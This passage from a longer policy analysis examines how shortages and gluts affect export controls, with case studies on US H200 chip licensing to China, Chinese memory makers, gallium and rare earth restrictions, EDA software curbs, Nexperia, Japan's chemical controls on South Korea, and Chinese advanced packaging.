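| No foundry capacity taken from American users | Hard to meet | Easy to meet |
| Exports of no more than half of American shipments | Limits volume | Still limits volume |
| Performance below a ceiling | Excludes the newest chips | Still excludes them |
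| Checks on the buyer and its remote users | Required | Still required |

The first two conditions would restrict almost nothing in a glut. If BIS relied on those alone, China could buy as many H200s as it wanted once American customers had enough. The limit on volume would still restrict its purchases, and BIS could still refuse a licence even when an exporter has met every condition.

### Security or allocation

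The Export Administration Act of 1979 allowed the US government to restrict exports for national security, for foreign policy, or because a good was in short supply at home. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the older law, lists only security and foreign policy among its aims. The export regulations still have a part on short supply, which covers items such as unprocessed western red cedar and horses exported by sea.

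Short-supply controls have usually applied to allies as well as rivals. In June 1973, after the price of soybeans had more than tripled in a year, the Nixon administration stopped soybean exports. A few days later, it let exporters fill half of their outstanding orders. It lifted the limits that autumn, when a large new harvest was on its way. Japan, an ally that bought most of its soybeans from the United States, suffered as much as any other buyer. Japan later helped to finance soybean farming in Brazil, which is now the world's largest soybean exporter.

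The January rule isn't a short-supply control of this kind. BIS issued it under the 2018 act and put its terms in a section on regional stability. The terms also apply only to sales to China and Macau. If BIS cared only about American customers' orders, it would have applied the same test to sales to France, since a chip sold there is just as unavailable to those customers.

BIS's stated reason is that China's computing power should not exceed that of the United States, and that sales to China should not use up foundry capacity in a way that harms American security. This makes some sense in a shortage. Suppose American companies have 100 chips, Chinese companies have 10, and Nvidia can make only 10 more. If American companies get the new chips, they lead by 110 to 10. If Chinese companies get them, the Americans lead by 100 to 20, so the gap is 80 chips instead of 100. In a glut, American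 companies already have 110 chips, and Nvidia can use spare capacity to make 10 more for Chinese companies. The Americans then lead by 110 to 20, a gap of 90.

A sale to China does twice as much damage to the American lead in a shortage as in a glut, because China gains chips and an American buyer goes without them. In a glut, the sale still adds to China's computing power. The supply test addresses only the American buyer's loss, which is loosely connected to security, since the buyer might have used the chips to choose advertisements. The test is therefore mostly about allocation. A government that wants to keep China's computing power down needs other conditions that don't depend on whether Americans have enough chips.

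### Approved in Washington, held up in Hong Kong

American companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals covered both Nvidia's H200 and AMD's rival to it, and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the approval of about one chip in four as a sign that officials weren't approving everything.

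But these approvals are surprisingly large for a year in which AI chip designers were competing for wafers and memory. The supply test may have given officials few grounds for refusal, because the H200 uses an older manufacturing process and Nvidia sent some packaging work to Amkor. Or officials may not have checked the claims very closely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

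In July, Kessler told Congress that exports of the chips so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). China's government was now the main obstacle. It wanted companies to use Chinese processors where they could, and most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

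By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). If the $2.4 billion of sales in Nvidia's accounts had included all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate is too high.

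If the estimate is right, the result was bad for everybody who wanted chips. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, so the Hong Kong stock held as much HBM as about 290,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Neither American nor Chinese companies were using it. A test based only on whether Americans will have to wait doesn't prevent this kind of waste.

Chinese companies clearly still wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Under the price test described above, a rise like this would normally point to the American control, but Chinese import limits and the worldwide rise in memory prices must explain some of it too.

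ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Nvidia fills those orders, it will earn far more from them than from the licensed H200s, which is another reason losing the H200 trade would matter little to it.

Kress didn't explain in November why Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s or whether it might start again. Nvidia might have stopped because of China's refusals, political trouble in Washington or better uses for the capacity. All three existed at the time, so the episode can't show that a supply test stopped the sales.

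### Spare chips and smuggling

In a shortage, legitimate customers are waiting for almost every unit, so a seller loses little by turning away an unfamiliar buyer. Once the shortage ends, a distributor with unsold stock has more reason to accept a doubtful order. Companies that bought too much may also resell what they don't need, and each resale makes it harder for the maker to know where a chip ends up.

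Smugglers' profits depend on the difference between the price inside the target country and the price outside. A glut lowers the outside price. If the control still works, the inside price falls much less, so smuggling each unit earns more. The end of a shortage therefore makes diversion easier and more profitable, and officials have to spend more on enforcement to get the same result.

A shortage doesn't prevent diversion. Huang acknowledged to congressional investigators in December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, suspects that two companies named in Nvidia's licence applications were fronts for smuggling. Yet Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to Inquisitr. Officials who accept such ratings during a shortage will find it harder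 to prevent diversion when the shortage ends.

It is very uncertain how many more chips would leak in a glut than in a shortage, because nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips in either. Large clusters of AI chips need power, cooling and repairs, which somewhat limits what a target can do with small, irregular batches of spare hardware.

### How high memory prices pay for rivals

A shortage can weaken a control by helping producers outside the coalition. Suppose an established memory maker can produce a chip for $2, while a newcomer spends $4. At a normal price of $3, the newcomer loses $1 on each chip and survives only as long as someone covers its losses. In a shortage the price rises to $12, and the newcomer makes $8 a chip. One year of those profits covers eight normal years of losses at the same output, or pays for a new factory.

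In 1986 Japan promised the United States that its companies would stop selling memory chips below cost. Japanese makers held back production, and prices jumped when demand recovered. The higher prices helped Samsung, which had been losing money on memory. It was making large profits by 1988 and was the world's biggest maker of DRAM by the early 1990s. American officials had wanted to help American companies, but most of them had already left the DRAM business.

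China's two main memory makers are now in Samsung's position. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) in Hefei makes DRAM, and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) in Wuhan makes flash memory, which stores data in phones and computers. CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker in 2025, but it had only about 4 percent of the market.

CXMT's prospectus for a share listing in Shanghai, published at the end of December 2025, shows how quickly high prices changed its finances. The company lost money every year from 2022 to 2024 but expected a profit of 2 to 3.5 billion yuan for 2025. Its revenue was about 32 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and it forecast 55 to 58 billion for the whole year. That implies 23 to 26 billion in the last three months, more than two-thirds as much as in the previous nine. CXMT also planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan from investors. Memory prices rose much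 further in 2026, so that year has very probably been its best by a wide margin.

YMTC publishes much less about its finances. High flash prices must have helped it too, but it set up a company for its third Wuhan factory in September 2025, before most of the price rise. The Chinese government wants a domestic memory industry whatever the price, so the shortage probably didn't cause all of this expansion, but it did make it cheaper for the state and more attractive to private investors.

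A shortage also brings customers to new suppliers. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that HP and Dell had begun testing CXMT's DRAM, and that the Taiwanese companies Acer and Asus were considering Chinese memory too. HP was considering using CXMT's chips in computers sold outside the United States if supplies stayed tight. These tests are better evidence that the companies were worried about supply than that they had switched suppliers. But testing takes months and a company only has to do most of it once, so a PC maker that has approved CXMT's chips during the shortage can easily keep buying them afterwards.

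Apple faced a similar choice in October 2022, when flash memory was plentiful and prices were falling. It had planned to use YMTC's flash in some iPhones, but put the plan on hold after criticism in Congress and new American export rules. Apple could buy from its other suppliers and lose little. A company that can't get enough memory for the computers it has already sold would find it much harder to give up a willing supplier.

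From December 2027, American law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, so PC makers are wary of using Chinese memory in anything for the American market. But most of the world's computers go to other buyers.

The United States doesn't stop China from buying ordinary memory, so the growth of Chinese memory makers undoes controls only indirectly. More Chinese output would reduce the shortfall the coalition could cause by restricting ordinary memory in future. Experience making DRAM is also useful for making HBM. Larger Chinese memory factories give Chinese toolmakers somewhere to sell and improve their machines. And once American PC makers rely on CXMT, they have a reason to oppose any measure that would hurt it.

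Controls on chipmaking tools matter most in the years when Chinese memory makers have the most to spend. CXMT and YMTC still use many foreign tools, which the coalition can refuse to supply or repair. The more strictly it refuses, the fewer chips the two companies can make with their profits from the shortage.

When the shortage ends, the newcomers will lose their unusually high profits. Past gluts have bankrupted weaker memory makers, including Germany's Qimonda in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. CXMT survived the 2023 slump despite heavy losses because state-backed investors kept funding its growth, and they would probably do so again. A glut might therefore slow CXMT down, but it would be unlikely to close the factories that the shortage helped pay for.

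### Keeping a control and denying a supply

Sellers and home buyers mainly affect a government's willingness to keep a control, while smugglers and rival producers affect how much supply it can deny. That willingness can rise while the ability to deny supply falls, or the reverse.

During a shortage, a control faces little political opposition, but high prices may be funding the factories that will one day replace the coalition's. In a glut, the control can deprive the target of the most supply, as it did in the worked example, but sellers also have the most to gain from its repeal.

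Political will can also change for reasons that have little to do with supply. The H200 went from barred to available under licence within weeks, in the middle of a shortage, after a summit between the American and Chinese presidents and months of lobbying. By December 2026, two House panels wanted a new export-control law before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). Throughout those twelve months, China couldn't make enough equivalent chips, and the American government's power to deny it H200s barely changed.

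A government's decision to relax a control is weak evidence of whether the control was working. Licence approvals reflect the government's willingness to deny a supply, but to learn whether it still can, we have to estimate the target's shortfall. A low number of deliveries doesn't prove that a control is working either, since Beijing itself kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland.

It is also much easier for a government to regain the will to restrict exports than the power to make the restrictions work. BIS can stop issuing licences in a day, although it can't take back chips that have already shipped. If CXMT and its toolmakers learn to do without the coalition's machines, no change in US policy will make them dependent again.

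## Inputs that are plentiful but made in one place

The memory shortage gave CXMT the profits to build more factories. In the 2010s, by contrast, gallium was so cheap that plants in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making it. That left China with about 99 percent of the world's primary supply (gallium from ore rather than scrap).

The United States imported only about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025, according to Schnebele (2026) in *Gallium*, an annual summary from the US Geological Survey. Yet the Survey estimated in 2024 that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, as Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) note in *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*.

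### Why the price hardly matters

Akimitsu explains the gap between those two numbers with a simple formula for an input's share of a product's cost:

Cost share = (price of the input × quantity used in each product) / cost of the product

If the input's price rises by 1 percent, the product's cost rises by 1 percent times the cost share. In symbols, with C for the product's cost, p for the input's price and θ for the cost share:

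∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ

The formula assumes that the manufacturer already uses the cheapest mix of inputs. Adjusting that mix slightly saves almost nothing, so the only effect left is the extra money it spends on the input.

Suppose a radar chip costs $1,000 to make and contains 50 cents' worth of gallium, a cost share of 0.05 percent. If the price of gallium doubles, the chip costs 50 cents more. If the price rises tenfold, it costs $4.50 more, which is still less than half a percent. The formula is exact only for small price changes, but after a large one the cost can't rise by more than the formula gives, because the manufacturer can keep buying the same quantities as before.

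The same metal can be a large cost for one company and a trivial one for its customer. Rare earths make up about 40 percent of the cost of a magnet but less than 1 percent of the value of a car, according to the IEA.

| Product | Input | Share of cost or price | Effect if the input's price triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Rare earths | Under 1% | 0.1% |
| Electric car | Battery minerals | About 3% | About 5% |
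| Transformer or power cable | Copper | 10–15% | Up to 20–30% |
| Permanent magnet | Rare earths | About 40% | Up to 80% |

The IEA calculated the effects for the two kinds of car. The formula gives the upper limits for copper and magnets.

A manufacturer that can't get an input at all can lose far more than the input's usual price. Suppose a carmaker earns $10,000 on each car after paying for parts, and each car needs $20 worth of magnets. Without the magnets it can't finish the car, so it loses the $10,000. It would pay almost that much for the magnets if it had to, which helps explain how yttrium could sell in Europe for 125 times its Chinese price.

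But a manufacturer that can afford to pay 125 times the usual price is also hard to hurt if some of the metal still reaches the market, because the companies that need it most can buy it and carry on. A government that withholds a cheap input therefore has to stop nearly all of it to do much damage. Similarly, in the model of Clayton and colleagues, power rises steeply as control of supply approaches 100 percent.

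A small market also makes the control cheap for the seller. China would lose a few million dollars a year if it ended all direct gallium sales to the United States, whereas Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion when the United States restricted a single chip.

### How China came to have the supply

Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, averages about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. The world's known bauxite holds more than a million tonnes of gallium, enough for over a thousand years at the 2025 rate of production. Refineries dissolve bauxite in caustic soda to make alumina, and some of the gallium dissolves with it. A refinery can extract that gallium by adding a recovery unit, without opening a new mine.

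Akimitsu points out that Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. A 2016 assessment estimated that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times as much gallium as was then produced. Production has more than doubled since, so the multiple is probably smaller now, but potential supply still exceeds production.

Gallium is also plentiful in China. Chinese plants made about 900 tonnes in 2025 and had the capacity to make 1,600. The idle capacity was more than 35 times what American manufacturers used that year. Japan and Russia, the only other primary producers, made 9 tonnes between them.

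Other minerals become more concentrated at each step between the ground and the factory, as Akimitsu's figures for China's share show.

| | Reserves in the ground | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | 52% | 69% | 90% |
| Graphite | 32% | 78% | 93% |
| Cobalt | 1.3% | Under 3% | 79% |

Rare earth magnets are made in the step after refining. China made about 50 percent of the main kind in 2005 and 94 percent in 2024, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront of the energy*. Geology gave China some advantage in rare earths, but companies and governments created most of this concentration, so others could in principle build alternatives.

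### The American gallium ban

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States. Kumar and Kotasthane looked for the drop in American manufacturers' gallium use that an effective ban would have caused, but didn't find it.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
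| Imports of gallium metal, tonnes | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, tonnes | 424 | 163 | 152 | 110 |
| Gallium consumption, tonnes | 19.7 | 17.8 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Average import price of the metal, per kg | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 |

Most of the drop in wafer imports probably had a cause other than the export control. China supplied less than 5 percent of America's imported wafers before the licensing began, and the licensing covered only the last five months of 2023. Wafer makers in other countries may have had trouble getting Chinese gallium, but that alone probably would not have cut American imports by more than half so quickly.

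American buyers paid $141 more per kilogram for the metal in 2025 than in 2024. The increase added about $3.5 million to the total cost of their imports of the metal, roughly a thousandth of the loss the Geological Survey had estimated for a total ban on gallium and germanium.

The ban did not fully cut off supply because it named only the United States, and Chinese gallium could still arrive there through other countries, such as Japan and Germany. The share of American gallium imports that came directly from China had already fallen from 55 percent in 2016–2019 to 21 percent in 2019–2022.

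Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China failed to gain lasting leverage over the United States. That seems right for a ban on one country, but their evidence is weaker on what would happen if China cut off every country. Their data end in January 2026, and in April the price outside China reached a record as China became stricter about exports to other countries too.

### Magnets and the truce

In April 2025, just after the United States raised its tariffs, China began requiring licences for seven of the heavier rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers use these magnets in electric motors, including the small ones for steering and seats. Exports fell sharply. In May, Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week. At the end of that month, about seven weeks after the control began, Suzuki paused production of its Swift in Japan.

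China eventually granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months. Magnets from other countries still sold at a significant premium, according to the IEA, because buyers no longer trusted the Chinese supply.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, adding five rare earths to the list and claiming authority over parts made abroad that contained Chinese rare earths or used Chinese technology. The United States does much the same with its foreign direct product rule. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of China's controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry. The estimate counts the full value of everything that needs the controlled materials, so it's closer to an upper limit than a forecast. A carmaker that ran out of magnets for a month would lose at most a month's sales, and could make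 up some of them later.

China suspended these controls for a year in November 2025, after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea. It suspended its ban on gallium exports to the United States at the same time. The United States paused its "affiliates rule", which had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklist.

When the year ran out, China extended the suspensions by only two months. It extended the rare earth suspension to 10 January 2027 while it negotiated a longer trade deal with Washington, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the gallium suspension to 27 January, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Global Times quoted a researcher who called this a sign of goodwill,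 but the short extension also leaves American manufacturers unsure for two more months whether they can rely on Chinese supplies.

The truce did not restore free trade. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China has required export licences for the original seven rare earths since April 2025. It also still requires licences for gallium exports and bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users.

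Because China has so much idle capacity, it can stop and restart gallium exports quickly. If it reaches a deal with the United States, its plants can fill orders within weeks. Taiwan couldn't make a similar offer with packaging in 2023 because TSMC had no spare capacity.

### Software that costs almost nothing to copy

Chip design software can't run short, because once a company has written a program, another copy costs it almost nothing. If a Chinese chip designer can't get the software, the reason has to be the seller, the law or the price.

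In late May 2025, BIS sent letters to the three main suppliers of EDA software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Cadence's letter required a licence for sales whenever a party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). BIS said the sales carried an unacceptable risk of military use. But Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the restriction as a response to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, which Washington thought broke the two sides' Geneva agreement. The outcome supports this account, because BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July as part of a trade deal, although nothing about the military risk had changed.

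The restriction immediately led Synopsys, which had earned about 16 percent of its revenue in China the year before, to suspend its financial forecasts, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. A maker of scarce chips can replace a lost Chinese sale by selling to other waiting buyers, but Synopsys could not, because its other customers could already buy as many copies of its software as they wanted.

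It's hard to say what Chinese designers lost. A complex chip takes a year or more to design, so five weeks without new licences or technical support probably delayed some projects but stopped few. Software already installed may keep working until its licence expires. Companies can also use stolen copies, but these come without support or the updates needed for new manufacturing processes.

The three suppliers have more than 70 percent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Chinese rivals wouldn't have to build factories to replace them, so a Chinese program that was good enough could spread through the whole industry very quickly. With a physical product, the rivals would first have to more than triple their output. Chinese suppliers still lack some of the tools needed for the most advanced chips. The American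 leverage therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the software, and market shares are a poor guide to how long that leverage will last.

### Nexperia's ordinary chips

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. It sells around 100 billion of them a year, and a modern car contains hundreds. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of its chips to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing.

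Wingtech was already on the American blacklist, so the affiliates rule of 29 September 2025 applied to Nexperia too. The next day the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from the Dongguan plant.

Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped work at its factory in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. It later put the cost of the shortage at about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. German suppliers such as Bosch put some workers on shorter hours.

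The ban ended much as the rare earth controls had. After Xi and Trump met on 30 October, China began exempting chips for civilian use, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. But Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute with its Chinese subsidiary, so supplies were still unreliable at the end of the year.

Infineon, Onsemi and several other companies make similar parts, and the world had no general shortage of diodes when the ban began. But a carmaker can't immediately put a different diode into a braking system. The carmaker or its supplier first has to test the part, sometimes redesign the circuit board, and get the change approved, which usually takes months. China could withhold only a modest share of the world's simple chips, but that included a very large share of the ones some carmakers had already approved. This gave China leverage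 for about as long as the testing would take.

### Japan's chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on three materials that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays. These were hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Japanese companies made about 70 percent of the world's high-purity hydrogen fluoride and about 90 percent of the other two.

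Until then, Japanese exporters could use one licence for many shipments. Now they had to apply for a licence for each contract and wait up to about 90 days. Japan said South Korea had been careless with sensitive goods. The two governments were also in a bitter dispute over compensation for Koreans whom Japanese companies had forced to work during the Second World War, and most South Koreans saw the controls as retaliation.

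Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero that August, but no chip factory had to stop production. Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks and found other sources, and Samsung reportedly got photoresist from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium. Japan also began approving some shipments that month. Japanese suppliers may have suffered more than their Korean customers in the first few months. Stella Chemifa, a leading Japanese producer of hydrogen fluoride, reported that its operating profit fell by nearly 90 percent in the quarter after the controls began.

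The South Korean company Soulbrain was making high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride in volume by January 2020, and SK Materials started producing the gas form that June. Japan removed the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to settle the compensation dispute. The threat had never stopped a factory, but it had permanently reduced Japan's hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea, which was by then buying over 80 percent less from Japan than in 2018. South Korea still bought most of its photoresist from Japan.

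### How long each input takes to replace

The cases differ much more in replacement time than in market share.

| Input | Withheld by | First factory stoppages | Rough time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car chips | China | Under 4 weeks | Several months |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Japan | None | 6 to 12 months |
| Gallium | China | None known in the United States | 2 to 3 years for each new plant |
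| Advanced photoresist | Japan | None | More than 3 years |
| Advanced design software | United States | None known | Years, with no good estimate |
| Rare earth magnets | China | About 7 weeks | A decade or more |

Factories stopped for lack of magnets and car chips, which are finished parts that suppliers make to a customer's specification. Buyers can get gallium and hydrogen fluoride from any supplier whose product is pure enough, so traders could redirect these materials more easily. An input is plausibly harder to replace quickly when the buyer has designed its product around it, though these few cases can't prove a rule.

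Manufacturers can also redesign their products to use less of the input. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and companies worked together to use less, and the IEA reports that Japanese demand fell by 30 percent. Switching to a different material is harder. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but are only about a tenth as strong as rare earth magnets, so a car that used them would need a bigger, heavier motor. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in some cheaper phones, but Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium arsenide in many military uses.

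### A year's supply in a warehouse

A plentiful input is usually easy to stockpile before a control begins. Chinese gallium plants, for example, could make a year's supply for the United States with less than 3 percent of their idle capacity. During a shortage, stockpiling is expensive and makes the shortage worse, because other companies can't use the units that one company stores.

Stockpiling these materials would cost little. At the average import price for 2025, a year of American gallium consumption is worth about $11 million, and even at the record price of April 2026 it would be about $35 million. The IEA puts the net operating cost of holding a year's imports of magnet rare earths, for all countries outside China, at around $200 million. China's potential demand for Nvidia's H200 was worth at least $40 billion by one estimate. A stock of those chips would be out of date within a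 few years, while gallium would be just as useful in 2040 if kept cool, since it melts at just under 30°C.

American manufacturers held only about nine weeks' worth of gallium at the end of 2025. Each company had little reason to hold more of a metal that had always been cheap and easy to get, and buying a lot now would mean paying the high price outside China. Stockpiling can also push up prices for everyone else. Morandi and Miller think uncoordinated government buying contributed to recent jumps in palladium and cobalt prices.

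Some carmakers were better prepared. Hyundai and Kia held about a year's worth of rare earths and magnets for their electric and hybrid cars, according to *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026).

A buyer also has to stockpile an input in the right form. A carmaker that stores rare earth oxide still needs it made into metal and then magnets, and China does most of that work too. The American government's list of possible purchases for 2025 included 450 tons of magnet blocks as well as 300 tons of oxide, according to USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026). Some plentiful inputs can't be stored for long. Photoresist can spoil within a year, and a software licence expires on a fixed date.

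A stockpile can cover a shortage only temporarily. If the United States had a year's supply of gallium and a new plant took three years to build, it would still be short for two years. A year's supply would be plenty for car chips but nearly useless as a long-term solution for magnets, unless someone used that year to start building factories.

### Why cheap supply keeps rivals out

Gallium is expensive outside China only because the Chinese government restricts exports, and the government could bring the price down at any time by lifting the restrictions. The high price therefore may not attract new producers, as high prices did for memory chips.

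The IEA finds that operating costs outside the dominant country are about 50 percent higher on average, and that a refinery costs between 20 and more than 150 percent more to build. Suppose a Chinese plant makes a kilogram for $200 and a European plant would need $300. At a normal price of $250, the European plant loses $50 on every kilogram. If China restricts exports and the price rises to $1,850, the same plant would make $1,550 a kilogram, but it would take two or three years to build. If China then relaxed its licensing on the day the plant opened, the price could fall back to $250, so a bank that understands this risk won't lend much on the basis of the $1,850 price.

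China could push the gallium price back down without expanding production, because its idle capacity is 14 times what Metlen plans to make in Greece. The high price of memory is a safer basis for investment, because no government can end a worldwide shortage by changing its export rules. In this way, a shortage can wear down a coalition's leverage faster than an export control on a plentiful good does.

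The usual remedy is for a government to guarantee the new plant a minimum price or lend to it cheaply, or for a customer to sign a long contract. Move the Needle reports that the European Investment Bank is lending €90 million towards Metlen's €295.5 million investment in bauxite, alumina and gallium. The American government has awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana to recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

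The cost-share formula suggests that customers could easily pay for this themselves, since tripling a carmaker's rare earth costs would make its cars only 0.1 percent more expensive. But carmakers mostly buy motors from companies that buy magnets, and it is the magnet makers that have to buy the rare earths. A magnet maker whose costs rise by 80 percent will lose its orders to a Chinese competitor unless its customers agree to pay more.

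### Will chip controls outlast mineral controls?

Camba argues in *War on the Rocks* that American chip controls will last much longer than China's controls on rare earths. Rare earth ores exist in many countries and Western chemists developed the main separation methods decades ago, so every Chinese threat encourages others to build refineries. Advanced chips are far harder to copy, and the best ones keep improving while China tries to catch up.

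Camba also thinks the American controls are more precise. The United States can block exports of chips above a certain performance level and still sell weaker ones, but a Chinese ban on rare earths supposedly raises prices for China's own manufacturers. China's refineries also face rising environmental and labour costs, while American chip companies can fund research from worldwide sales.

Some evidence supports this. The IEA found that rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated in 2025, while refining of most other key minerals became more concentrated. South Korea's hydrogen fluoride industry shows that a threatened buyer can act quickly when the chemistry is manageable. Kumar and Kotasthane make a similar distinction between inputs that other countries can't make, such as advanced lithography machines, and inputs that those countries stopped making because China's were cheaper,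 such as gallium.

But the argument is too optimistic about magnets. Camba expects new projects to reduce China's advantage considerably by the early 2030s if they open as planned. The IEA estimates that existing plants outside China, even with their planned expansions, would meet only about 25 percent of demand outside China for refined magnet rare earths in 2035, and less than 20 percent of demand for magnets. Announced new projects would narrow the gap but not close it. Producers also need specialized equipment as well as knowledge of the chemistry. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for an important step in making high-performance magnets, and its equipment reportedly costs more than ten times as much as the Chinese version.

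The claim about Chinese prices is also doubtful, since dysprosium became cheaper in China in the spring of 2026 while exports were restricted. Camba cites a 40 percent rise in the price of neodymium and praseodymium in August 2025, but China's licensing rules didn't cover either metal.

Threats encourage alternatives to American chips too. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by spending more on research. A control can also end for political reasons long before anyone has replaced the product, as the sudden approval of H200 sales showed.

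Camba is probably right that it will take China longer to match the best chips and lithography machines than it will take other countries to make their own gallium. The gap is smaller for magnets, and how quickly a control does damage matters as well as how long it lasts. A carmaker without magnets can stop production within two months, while an AI company that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. China didn't need a control that would last ten years to get the United States to lift its software controls after five weeks and pause the affiliates rule after about six.

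## Packaging and memory in China's AI chip production

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, needs both packaging and HBM for its best Ascend processors, as Nvidia does for its own. Both inputs were short worldwide in 2025, but Huawei has struggled much more with memory. This suggests that the shortages were not what held back Chinese AI chips, since they would have made both inputs hard to get. The United States and its allies can withhold almost all of the world's HBM, but Chinese companies can package AI chips themselves.

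### Packaging without TSMC

TSMC's 90 percent share of CoWoS-type packaging gives that stage a very high concentration score. But CoWoS is only TSMC's version of 2.5D packaging. A Chinese designer can use any process that puts a processor close enough to its memory, and it can buy such packaging in China.

Most of that work goes to SJ Semiconductor of Jiangyin, near Shanghai. In 2024 it had about 85 percent of China's 2.5D packaging market and 8 percent of the world's, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB 5B in IPO* (2026). A supplier of that size hardly affects a world index, but it can meet the needs of a country whose designers use only a few percent of the world's packaging.

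The chipmaker SMIC and the packager JCET founded SJ as a joint venture. The United States blacklisted both SJ and SMIC in December 2020, and SMIC sold its stake in SJ the following year. The blacklisting doesn't seem to have stopped SJ's growth. Its revenue rose from 1.6 billion yuan in 2022 to 6.5 billion in 2025, and it went from a loss of 329 million yuan to a profit of 923 million.

SJ earned 74 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from one customer it doesn't name, up from 41 percent in 2022. The customer could well be Huawei, since DIGITIMES reports that SJ has taken orders from Huawei, and Wang describes the two companies as close in *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner*.

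A rough calculation suggests that SJ could package about 550,000 Ascend 910Cs a year. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks. A 12-inch wafer has room for perhaps 20 packages of that size. TSMC's CoWoS capacity averaged about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024. If SJ's 8 percent share applied to wafers as well as sales, it was packaging around 2,300 wafers a month.

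SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. Most were 910Bs, which are about half the size of a 910C, so SJ probably had spare capacity that year. It has since finished a third factory in Jiangyin, and DIGITIMES's *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* reports that it is building a plant in Shanghai for stacking chips vertically. JCET and Tongfu, another Chinese packager, are also competing for these orders. Tongfu learned much of the technology by working with AMD.

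In 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Patel and colleagues, it didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools. The request fits the other evidence that memory was the tightest limit on China's AI chip production, though a government might hide what it needs most.

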